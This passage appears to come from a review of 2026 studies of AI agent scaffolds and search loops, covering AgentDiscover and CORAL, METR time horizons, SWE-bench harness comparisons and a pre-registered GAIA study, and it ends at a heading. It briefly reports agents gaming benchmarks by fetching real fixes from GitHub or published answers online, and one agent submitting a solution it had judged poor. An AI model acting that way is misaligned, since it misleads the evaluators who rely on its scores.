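| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 | 1,156 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 | 1,174 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival did with $118. These estimates use list prices and include the cost of the meta agent.

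AtCoder's heuristic programming contests ask entrants to find the best solution they can to a hard optimisation problem. Farahbakhsh and colleagues took five past contests, gave each system the same budget for Claude Opus 5 ($120 to $200, depending on the contest) and scored the resulting programs on the official tests. AgentDiscover's programs would have come first among the original entrants in all five contests, CORAL's in three and OpenEvolve's in one. In AHC025, one of the contests, AgentDiscover matched the human winner's average after spending about $22, while the next system to do so spent $73. At $100 each, AgentDiscover would also have won two more contests, in which the researchers ran only CORAL for comparison. Models may have seen solutions to past contests in training, which would inflate the rankings against people more than AgentDiscover's lead over systems using the same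 model.

The other large comparison covers six mathematical and five computer-systems tasks. AgentDiscover led on seven and tied for the best score on four. All the systems used Claude Opus 4.6, but they ran under different limits. For all but one task, the rivals' scores come from *CORAL* (2026), in which Qu, Zheng and colleagues gave the loops three hours or 100 iterations, whichever was longer, and gave the CORAL system as long as the quickest loop took. Farahbakhsh and colleagues limited AgentDiscover to 100 candidates but allowed each session up to eight hours. An agent can make many model calls and run many private experiments for each candidate, so counting candidates leaves out much of the work, as Oved and colleagues showed for loops and simple sampling.

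The exception is signal processing, where the evaluator program had accepted invalid solutions. Correcting the evaluator cut AgentDiscover's score from 0.9259 to 0.7948. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reran every rival with the corrected program, and AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016.

### Separating agent control from the rest of the system

CORAL helps to separate the effect of agent control from the effect of AgentDiscover's other features. A CORAL agent also decides what to read, when to test and when to submit. It keeps past attempts, notes and reusable procedures in ordinary folders, and it has neither scheduled resets nor a meta agent. If the step from OpenEvolve to CORAL roughly represents agent control, the share of AgentDiscover's gain that was already there with CORAL is

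share = (CORAL − OpenEvolve) ÷ (AgentDiscover − OpenEvolve)

| Task | OpenEvolve | CORAL | AgentDiscover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 627.2 | 618.4 | 618.0 | 96% |
| AHC025, millions (lower is better) | 95.9 | 25.9 | 19.2 | 91% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,774 | 4,566 | 4,651 | 90% |
| AHC041, millions | 76.3 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 60% |
| AHC015, millions | 144.4 | 156.2 | 168.7 | 49% |
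| Kernel, cycles at $118 (lower is better) | 1,174 | 1,148 | 960 | 12% |

The shares are rough, since the last few points on a task may be much harder to gain than the first, but the contrast is large. On transaction scheduling, most of the gain over OpenEvolve appears as soon as an agent directs the search. Qu and colleagues' own tests support this reading. When they stopped CORAL from writing notes and procedures, it still scored 4,444 on that task, so its memory accounts for only a small part of its lead over OpenEvolve. Its agents also tested 61% of their candidates on this task before submitting them, which often caught programs that would not compile. In OpenEvolve, finding the same fault uses up an evaluation.

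Agent control alone helped very little on the kernel task. CORAL was slightly behind OpenEvolve at $25, and EvoX, where a program picks what the model sees, finished ahead of CORAL. AgentDiscover's large lead on this task must therefore depend on something else in its design. One possible explanation is that CORAL wastes money by interrupting its agents to deliver reminders. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that these interruptions caused CORAL to lose about 10% of its model calls. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because CORAL made no progress as spending rose from $100 to $118.

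Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested some of AgentDiscover's other features separately. They replayed eight sessions with the history in plain files instead of the database, and the agents needed 1.4 times as many model calls before their first submission. This shows that the database lets agents read the history in fewer calls, but the test did not measure final scores.

The meta agent seemed to help more. The researchers copied five transaction-scheduling runs at three points each and gave the meta agent's advice only to the copies. The next agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of the 15 copies, compared with 33% without advice. However, the searching agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the adviser was the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the benefit may come from the stronger model's ideas. On the kernel task, where AgentDiscover had its largest lead, one model did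 both jobs. No experiment removed a feature on that task and measured the final score, so the source of the lead remains unknown.

The two papers also allow a rough test of the bitter-lesson argument, which implies that agent-run search should pull further ahead as models improve. With Claude Opus 4.6, Qu and colleagues got the kernel down to 2,740 cycles with OpenEvolve and 1,350 with one CORAL agent. With Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, Farahbakhsh and colleagues got 1,174 and 1,148 respectively, so the gap nearly disappeared. This is weak evidence because the two teams used different budgets and stopping rules, but both systems still had room to improve, since AgentDiscover reached 960.

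Agent-run search can depend heavily on the model. A single CORAL agent reached 2.6360 on circle packing with Claude Opus 4.6 but 2.3531 with MiniMax M2.5, an open model that ran in different agent software. Qu and colleagues did not run MiniMax in a fixed loop, so their results don't show whether the two models' scores would have been closer there.

Adding agents gave mixed results. Four CORAL agents with a shared memory cut the kernel from 1,350 cycles to 1,103 and beat the best of four separate runs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent with four on transaction scheduling. The four agents found good solutions sooner but did no better for the same money.

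### How far the comparison can be trusted

The main results come from single runs, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated only nine tasks, two or three times each. AgentDiscover had the better average on all nine. On the kernel task, its two runs reached 960 and 1,010 cycles, while EvoX reached 1,098 and 1,139 and CORAL 1,148 and 1,151. If all five systems were equally good, AgentDiscover would take the top two places among the ten runs only once in 45 times. EvoX's lead over CORAL is much less certain, because if those two were equally good, both EvoX runs would still beat both CORAL runs one time in six. Single runs can also be misleading, since ShinkaEvolve's two runs reached 1,156 and 1,652 cycles.

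The repeated runs are less decisive on other tasks. Results from three runs each of AgentDiscover and CORAL overlapped on three of six tasks, including two of the three AtCoder contests. Only AgentDiscover has new runs on transaction scheduling and Cloudcast. Farahbakhsh and colleagues state that its worst run on Cloudcast beats every rival's best run, but the rival figures are averages of four runs, so they cannot support that claim.

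The researchers who built AgentDiscover also ran the competing loops on the kernel and contest tasks, using the loops' default settings. That choice is defensible, but a team that knows its own system well can easily get better results from it. AgentDiscover beat several complicated loops, but none of the comparisons included the greedy rule or independent sampling, two simpler methods that have matched or beaten elaborate loops at equal cost.

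AgentDiscover also imposes some structure. Its instructions require a named idea and a predicted score for every candidate, its steering messages urge the agent to change course when scores level off, and its sessions have limits on time and candidates. CORAL goes further by reminding the agent to reflect and write a note after every submission. After five submissions without improvement, it also tells the agent to find a fundamentally different approach and build it on the best-scoring attempt so far, which is the greedy rule in words. The agents can interpret or ignore this advice, while a model in a fixed loop has no such choice. But people still decided in advance when the agent should reconsider its strategy, so a high score with these prompts is weaker evidence that a model would notice by itself that it was stuck.

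### A comparison in which OpenEvolve did well

*AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) reports a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a memory called the KV cache, and eviction algorithms discard part of that memory to save space. Four methods searched for a better eviction algorithm. All four used Claude Fable 5.1 and could test ten algorithms, and each search ran three times. The score is the average accuracy on 200 questions about long texts, across two models and six levels of compression.

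| Method | Starting point | After 1 algorithm | After 10 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | RestoreKV | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| AutoAssumption | RestoreKV | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| AIDE, a tree search over programs | RestoreKV | 72.8 | 78.5 |
| Model working from scratch | Task description only | 49.3 | 71.4 |

OpenEvolve finished more than eight points above the model working from scratch, but it began with the code of RestoreKV, a strong published algorithm that scores 72.9 by itself. The model working from scratch had to invent an algorithm from the task description, and after ten attempts its average was still below the score of the program the others had been given. The gap therefore combines the benefits of the loop and the head start, and the experiment cannot separate them. Sadalski and colleagues call the from-scratch condition "a lower reference" and do not present the comparison as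 a test of agent control.

The near-tie between OpenEvolve and AutoAssumption is more informative, because both began with RestoreKV. AutoAssumption uses an agent, but a long prompt prescribes the agent's procedure. The agent must change one stated assumption of an existing algorithm, derive a new algorithm from that change and prove it correct in the proof checker Lean before testing it. The final difference of 0.4 points is about the size of the error from using only 200 questions, so neither method has a clear lead. The search was also very short, at ten candidates. Sadalski and colleagues reduced OpenEvolve to one island with room for 20 programs, so its elaborate selection rules could have little effect. To test agent control, they would need to start every method from RestoreKV and let one agent decide what to read, which experiments to run and when to submit.

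## Software tasks under simple and elaborate agent scaffolds

AgentDiscover and CORAL gave an agent control of a search that a fixed loop would otherwise run. On ordinary software tasks, such as repairing a bug, most testers already use agents and choose between simple and elaborate scaffolds. The simplest scaffolds give the model little more than a command line. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex add long instructions and special tools, and Claude Code can also start helper agents. In most of the 2026 comparisons below, elaborate scaffolds solved about as many tasks as simple ones, although costs sometimes differed severalfold. The large gaps in scores that did appear often depended on the time limit or the model.

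### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt most of them first. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times and relies on estimates for the remaining tasks. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

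p(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p(t) is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

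METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small development set and then measures the horizon on a separate, larger set, so a lucky choice of scaffold does not inflate the result.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, and some readers suspected that commercial products would give longer horizons. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one. Of the commercial products, Codex is closer to ReAct, with a better file-editing tool. Claude Code is also a simple loop at its core, but the model can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

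In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. METR made each sample by redrawing the results at random, with replacement, and then recalculated both horizons. The first result is almost an even split and the second favours Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant, which would usually require a figure below about 2.5% or above 97.5%.

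These percentages don't show how large the difference is. If the horizons are noisy, a moderate advantage could still produce a nearly even split, so the test is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equal. The products were also compared with strong scaffolds. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

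METR then checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens. It recalculated the horizon at different levels of token use, counting any unfinished run as a failure. For Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the horizon was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

The transcripts showed failures that the horizon alone would not reveal. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work "if you want", although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of times the agent could query a function, the agent used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them. Changing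 course and gathering evidence are part of open-ended reasoning, and here the model was free to decide how to do both but decided badly. METR suggests that some changes to the prompts, such as encouraging the agent not to give up early, might improve performance moderately.

### Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) puts tighter limits on the size of the effect. The study ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public Python projects. Mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold of roughly 100 lines from the first section, gives the model a command line and never shortens the conversation. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and they compress the history when it gets long. The agents worked offline because, in early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen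 models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted the remaining 447. The table gives the percentage solved on the larger set. Each figure comes from one run, except the DeepSeek figures, which average two. The Opus figures cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three scaffolds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
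|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were equivalent within five points on each of the four models: the whole 90% interval for the difference lay between −5 and +5 points. This is stronger evidence than METR's because it rules out a difference larger than five points, whereas METR only failed to detect one. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

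Liu and Han also reran unchanged setups to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. On the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

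The special tools may matter little because capable models can find ways to work without them. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, Claude Opus 5 edited files through the command line instead. It solved 36 and 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 when it had the full set of tools.

OpenCode did affect scores with particular models, but in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. A limit on the length of a single response was probably part of the cause. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue after cutting off a response, and 34 attempts ended this way; 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the cutoff. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45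 hardest tasks.

In other comparisons, too, the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and another small scaffold, Pi, scored within about two points of each other with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Pi trailed OpenCode by 7.5 points with a model called Inkling. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of coding requests on a repository that kept all their earlier changes. With each of four models, mini-SWE-agent completed at least as many chains as Codex, Pi or a scaffold from OpenHands. The differences ranged from zero to 29 points, and the largest was for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. A tester who tried only that model would conclude that elaborate scaffolds are harmful, although GPT-5.6 completed as many chains in the OpenHands scaffold as in mini-SWE-agent.

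### What an elaborate scaffold costs

The choice of scaffold can affect cost much more than it affects the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, Liu and Han found that an attempt cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Part of the difference in token use comes from text that a scaffold sends with every model call. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. The number of calls also matters, because the model rereads the growing conversation each time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per attempt in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions. *A coding agent's harness can triple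 its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports a similar result from researchers at Berkeley, who tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Changing the scaffold moved scores by only a few points but multiplied costs.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (July 2026), Vats and Golev found that the choice of scaffold affected token use much more than scores. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. These figures include tokens spent on failed tasks.

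That ratio is probably too high. Goose solved 48% of the tasks and averaged 18 turns per task, so its figure implies only about 750 tokens per turn:

28,142 × 0.48 ÷ 18 ≈ 750

This is implausibly low for an agent that rereads its instructions and history on every turn. Even mini-SWE-agent averaged about 46,000 input tokens per step with GLM-5.3-Flash in Liu and Han's tests, although those tasks were harder. Goose's total may therefore leave out repeated input that OpenCode's includes. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one likely cause of the gap.

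The scaffolds also failed in different ways. When Goose failed, it mostly stopped without a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong answer or reached its limit of 40 turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The patterns were broadly similar for both models, so a user can face different problems with two scaffolds that score nearly the same.

### How a tight budget can look like a lack of ability

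Some studies report much larger gaps in scores. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that researchers should disclose their scaffolds, cite score differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Outside coding, a pre-registered comparison on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, found that changing the scaffold shifted scores by 28 points. But large gaps can have trivial causes. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected.

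Time limits are another cause. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, found faults in 28 of them, and released a repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. On this version, they compared Codex with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own baseline scaffold, using OpenAI models. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30. An earlier abstract of the paper, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, put the largest drop at 29.9 points.

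When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, the GPT-5.4 gap closed and the GPT-5.4 mini gap shrank to about five points. They conclude that Terminus-2 was mostly slower, not less capable. Extra time should have made little difference if Terminus-2 had prevented the models from finding solutions at all. Across all the scaffolds they tested, more than half of failed attempts had reached the time limit.

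The effect of a limit can be written as

score at budget B = S × F(B)

where S is the score with no effective limit and F(B) is the share of successful attempts that finish within B. Two scaffolds with the same S can have very different scores if one needs more time or tokens to reach its solutions. Liu and Han illustrated this by taking completed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counting every attempt that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure.

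| Scaffold | Solved without the limit | Share of successes within the limit | Solved within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82.7% | 65% | 53.5% |
| OpenCode | 82.9% | 59% | 49.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7% | 41% | 33.7% |

The recount turned a tie into a gap of almost 20 points, although the model and its solutions were the same. It may exaggerate the effect of the limit, because an agent that knew about the limit might have worked more efficiently. METR checked more directly by rerunning its test with four times as many tokens, and in that case the original limit had not been the problem.

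A limit on steps can also make a model look less capable than it is. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, asked models to write missing methods (short named pieces of code) for Django, a Python web framework. In one condition, the model received the surrounding file and answered in a single call. In the other, it worked as an agent, received only the file's location and had to find and read the code itself. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained for agentic coding, scored 66.6% with a single call but only 39.6% as an agent with ten steps. With 75 steps it reached 63.5%, so most of the apparent loss of ability came from the step limit.

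Which model scored higher also depended on whether the models had a single call or ten steps. Among the smaller models, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 52.9% with a single call, while a version trained for agentic work scored 5.9%, often because it answered in the wrong format. As agents with ten steps, the ordinary version scored zero and the trained version scored 24.5%. Neither score alone shows how well these models write code.

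A longer time limit helps only the attempts that need it, so giving it to one competitor is unfair. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) withdrew a leaderboard score from OpenBlock Labs, which had given its agent 30 minutes on every task. Most tasks allowed five minutes, and the change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks. For version 4.0 of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with generous resources to find settings that would not affect the results. It then gave every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely run out of time.

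Generous limits suit a test of whether a model can solve a task at all. But a user with a deadline also needs the agent to be fast, so a tight limit is appropriate if the tester reports the result as performance within that limit.

### Agent loops, checkable tasks and longer horizons

The small differences between coding scaffolds do not show that fixed loops and open-ended agents would score alike. In Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent, the model chooses what to read, which command to run next and when to stop. Triframe imposes more structure, but copies of the model still supply the advice, proposed actions and ratings. None of these comparisons included a fixed pipeline such as Agentless or a search loop such as OpenEvolve. Shibaev and colleagues compared a single call with an agent, but the single call included the relevant file, so the freedom to explore could add little.

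The tasks also have automatic checks and mostly clear goals, so the model has little problem framing to do. These studies don't show whether a scaffold would matter more or less on work where the model must decide what counts as a good result.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR has begun to test models on more open-ended tasks and on tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's original results showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

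METR needed new tasks because its older ones were no longer hard enough to separate the strongest models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR still considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With that much uncertainty, a scaffold could double a model's horizon without the test detecting it.

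Longer tasks are expensive to build. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Tasks that depend on judgement are hard to score. Newsroom America describes two that METR added in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's February comparison of scaffolds used only tasks that could be scored automatically.

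## A pre-registered comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA

Most of the software comparisons, including METR's, found that scaffold choice made little difference to scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences on questions for a general-purpose assistant, up to 28 percentage points for one model. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. But the 28-point figure depends on how runs cut short by a software defect are treated, and on a baseline scaffold that had different tools.

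### GAIA and the three scaffolds

GAIA is a set of 466 questions that have short, checkable answers but take several steps to work out. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) quotes one of the easier ones, about how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his record marathon pace. An agent has to look up the pace and the distance, then calculate the time. Other questions come with a spreadsheet, a PDF or a sound recording.

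*GAIA* (2023), which introduced the questions, sorts them into three levels by the number of steps and tools they need. According to *AIOS* (2024), Level 1 questions take at most five steps, and Level 2 questions take five to ten steps and several tools. An agent can usually reach the answer by more than one route, so the model has to choose a strategy and judge what it finds, but it does not have to frame the problem.

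Starace tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 on 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions. Each model attempted each question three times in each scaffold, which makes 6,255 planned runs. GAIA's own scoring program marked the answers. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, the usual loop of thought and action, in a standard public version that Starace left unchanged.
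- Planner-actor-rater, in which a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- Plan-then-execute, in which the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, and then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

ReAct leaves the most decisions to the model, while plan-then-execute makes it choose a strategy before it has seen any evidence.

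### Results by model and level

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after removing the runs affected by the defect. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds when those runs are counted as wrong. Both gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap | Gap with hit runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
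| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
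| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

At Level 1, the scaffold hardly mattered for the three strongest models. At Level 2, ReAct was the worst scaffold for every model except Haiku, which did worst with plan-then-execute at both levels.

Because the gap is the best score minus the worst, it can never be negative, and a small gap will appear even if the scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5.5's six-point gap at Level 2 may be an example. The 95% interval for the difference between its best and worst scaffolds runs from a 13-point advantage for plan-then-execute to a two-point advantage for ReAct.

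ReAct also made more tool calls, despite its lower scores. At Level 2 it averaged 22 per run, compared with nine for planner-actor-rater and six for plan-then-execute. Gemini with plan-then-execute had the highest Level 2 score and the lowest cost, about $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

Starace reports that the two structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often than ReAct at Level 2. Averaged across models, 57% of runs with a tool error ended in a correct answer with planner-actor-rater, 51% with plan-then-execute and 38% with ReAct. But Haiku's 100% with planner-actor-rater comes from a single run. Without Haiku, planner-actor-rater and ReAct both average 43%.

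### Why the largest gap is either 14 or 28 points

Midway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's software library did not recognise. The code appeared when a model failed to fetch a web page, and it caused 314 runs to end early. All of these runs used Claude models in one of the two structured scaffolds. ReAct runs were unaffected because they used a different browsing tool.

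Opus made 258 attempts at Level 2 with planner-actor-rater. It got 180 right, and the defect ended 43 of the others. The score is therefore

180 ÷ 258 = 69.8% with the 43 runs counted as wrong

180 ÷ (258 − 43) = 83.7% with the 43 runs removed

ReAct scored 55.8% either way, so the gap is 14 points or 28. Counting the affected runs as wrong is too harsh, because it assumes that none would have succeeded. Removing them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That may be too generous, because the error arose when a model tried to fetch a page whose address was no longer in its context, which is more likely in long runs, and these probably involve harder questions. If half of the 43 affected runs would have succeeded, the gap would be about 22 points. The defect affected none of Opus's first attempts, so comparing only first attempts would avoid most of this guesswork.

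At Level 1, removing the runs affected by the defect has the opposite effect, shrinking Opus's gap between scaffolds from 13 points to 3. ReAct had looked like Opus's best scaffold by a wide margin only because the defect lowered the other two scores.

### What happened to the four predictions

Starace predicted that changing the scaffold would move at least one model's Level 1 score by ten points or more. There is strong evidence that it did for Haiku, which scored higher with ReAct than with plan-then-execute. With every run counted, the 95% interval for the difference is 11 to 35 points.

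Another prediction was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. With the hit runs removed, it led at Level 2 by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models. Its leads of six points for Gemini and two for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. At Level 1, it had a clear lead only for Sonnet. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model's family, although with only one model each from Google and OpenAI, it is hard to separate the effect of the family from that of the individual model.

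Starace also expected plan-then-execute to help most on questions with attached documents. This prediction failed. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level supported it, and that one no longer did once the hit runs were removed. The test was weak, though, because only 16 questions had documents, and at Level 2 Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the document questions correctly with ReAct.

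The most important prediction for testing was that Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would depend less on their scaffold than Haiku and Sonnet. Starace rejects it because Opus, the most capable of the Claude models, had the largest gap between scaffolds at Level 2. In a regression, scaffold effects also differed between models by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001).

The rejection of the prediction is less certain than it sounds, because the three stronger models did have smaller gaps on average (17 points compared with 24 at Level 2, and 4 compared with 19 at Level 1). The averages still favour the prediction when the hit runs are counted as wrong. Opus looks more like one large exception than evidence of a reversed trend.

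That exception also depends entirely on ReAct. Planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute had identical tools, and their Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, three for Sonnet and one for Opus. In this comparison, the Claude models depended less on their scaffold as they became more capable, as Starace had predicted. The difference was four points for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini.

### What the study's flaws could do to the gap

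The difference in tools is the most serious flaw. ReAct had a web browser that it had to navigate page by page, while the other scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. If search suits these questions better, much of the 28-point gap could come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work. ReAct's many tool calls fit this explanation, since browsing usually takes more calls than searching. Starace acknowledges the problem and treats the comparison between the two structured scaffolds as the unconfounded one.

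There is a little independent evidence against ReAct. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and changed only the scaffold. ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models, by up to 27 points. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

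Starace had also planned to turn on reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying, but left it off to control costs. A written plan may supply some of the same thinking. If so, reasoning mode would help ReAct most and narrow the gap.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA. More reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, the result could be chance, since 36 coin tosses give 21 or more heads about one time in five. The result is therefore only weak evidence that extra reasoning harmed those models, though it is good evidence that it did not reliably help them.

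Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, and all the incomplete ones used Claude models. Apart from those lost to the defect, only 34 runs were missing, too few to change the largest gaps much. In some of these 34, Haiku had exceeded its context limit, mostly when using the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Counting those runs as failures is reasonable, because a scaffold that fills the context is partly responsible for the result.

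The answers to the questions are public, which could distort the gap in either direction. A model that memorised an answer during training can give it in any scaffold, which would make the scaffolds look more alike. An agent may also find the answers online, as Kapoor and colleagues found in eight cases on AssistantBench, another test of web research. If a search tool finds published answers more easily than a browser does, the structured scaffolds would gain an unfair advantage and the gap would grow.

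### Whether scaffold effects shrink as models improve

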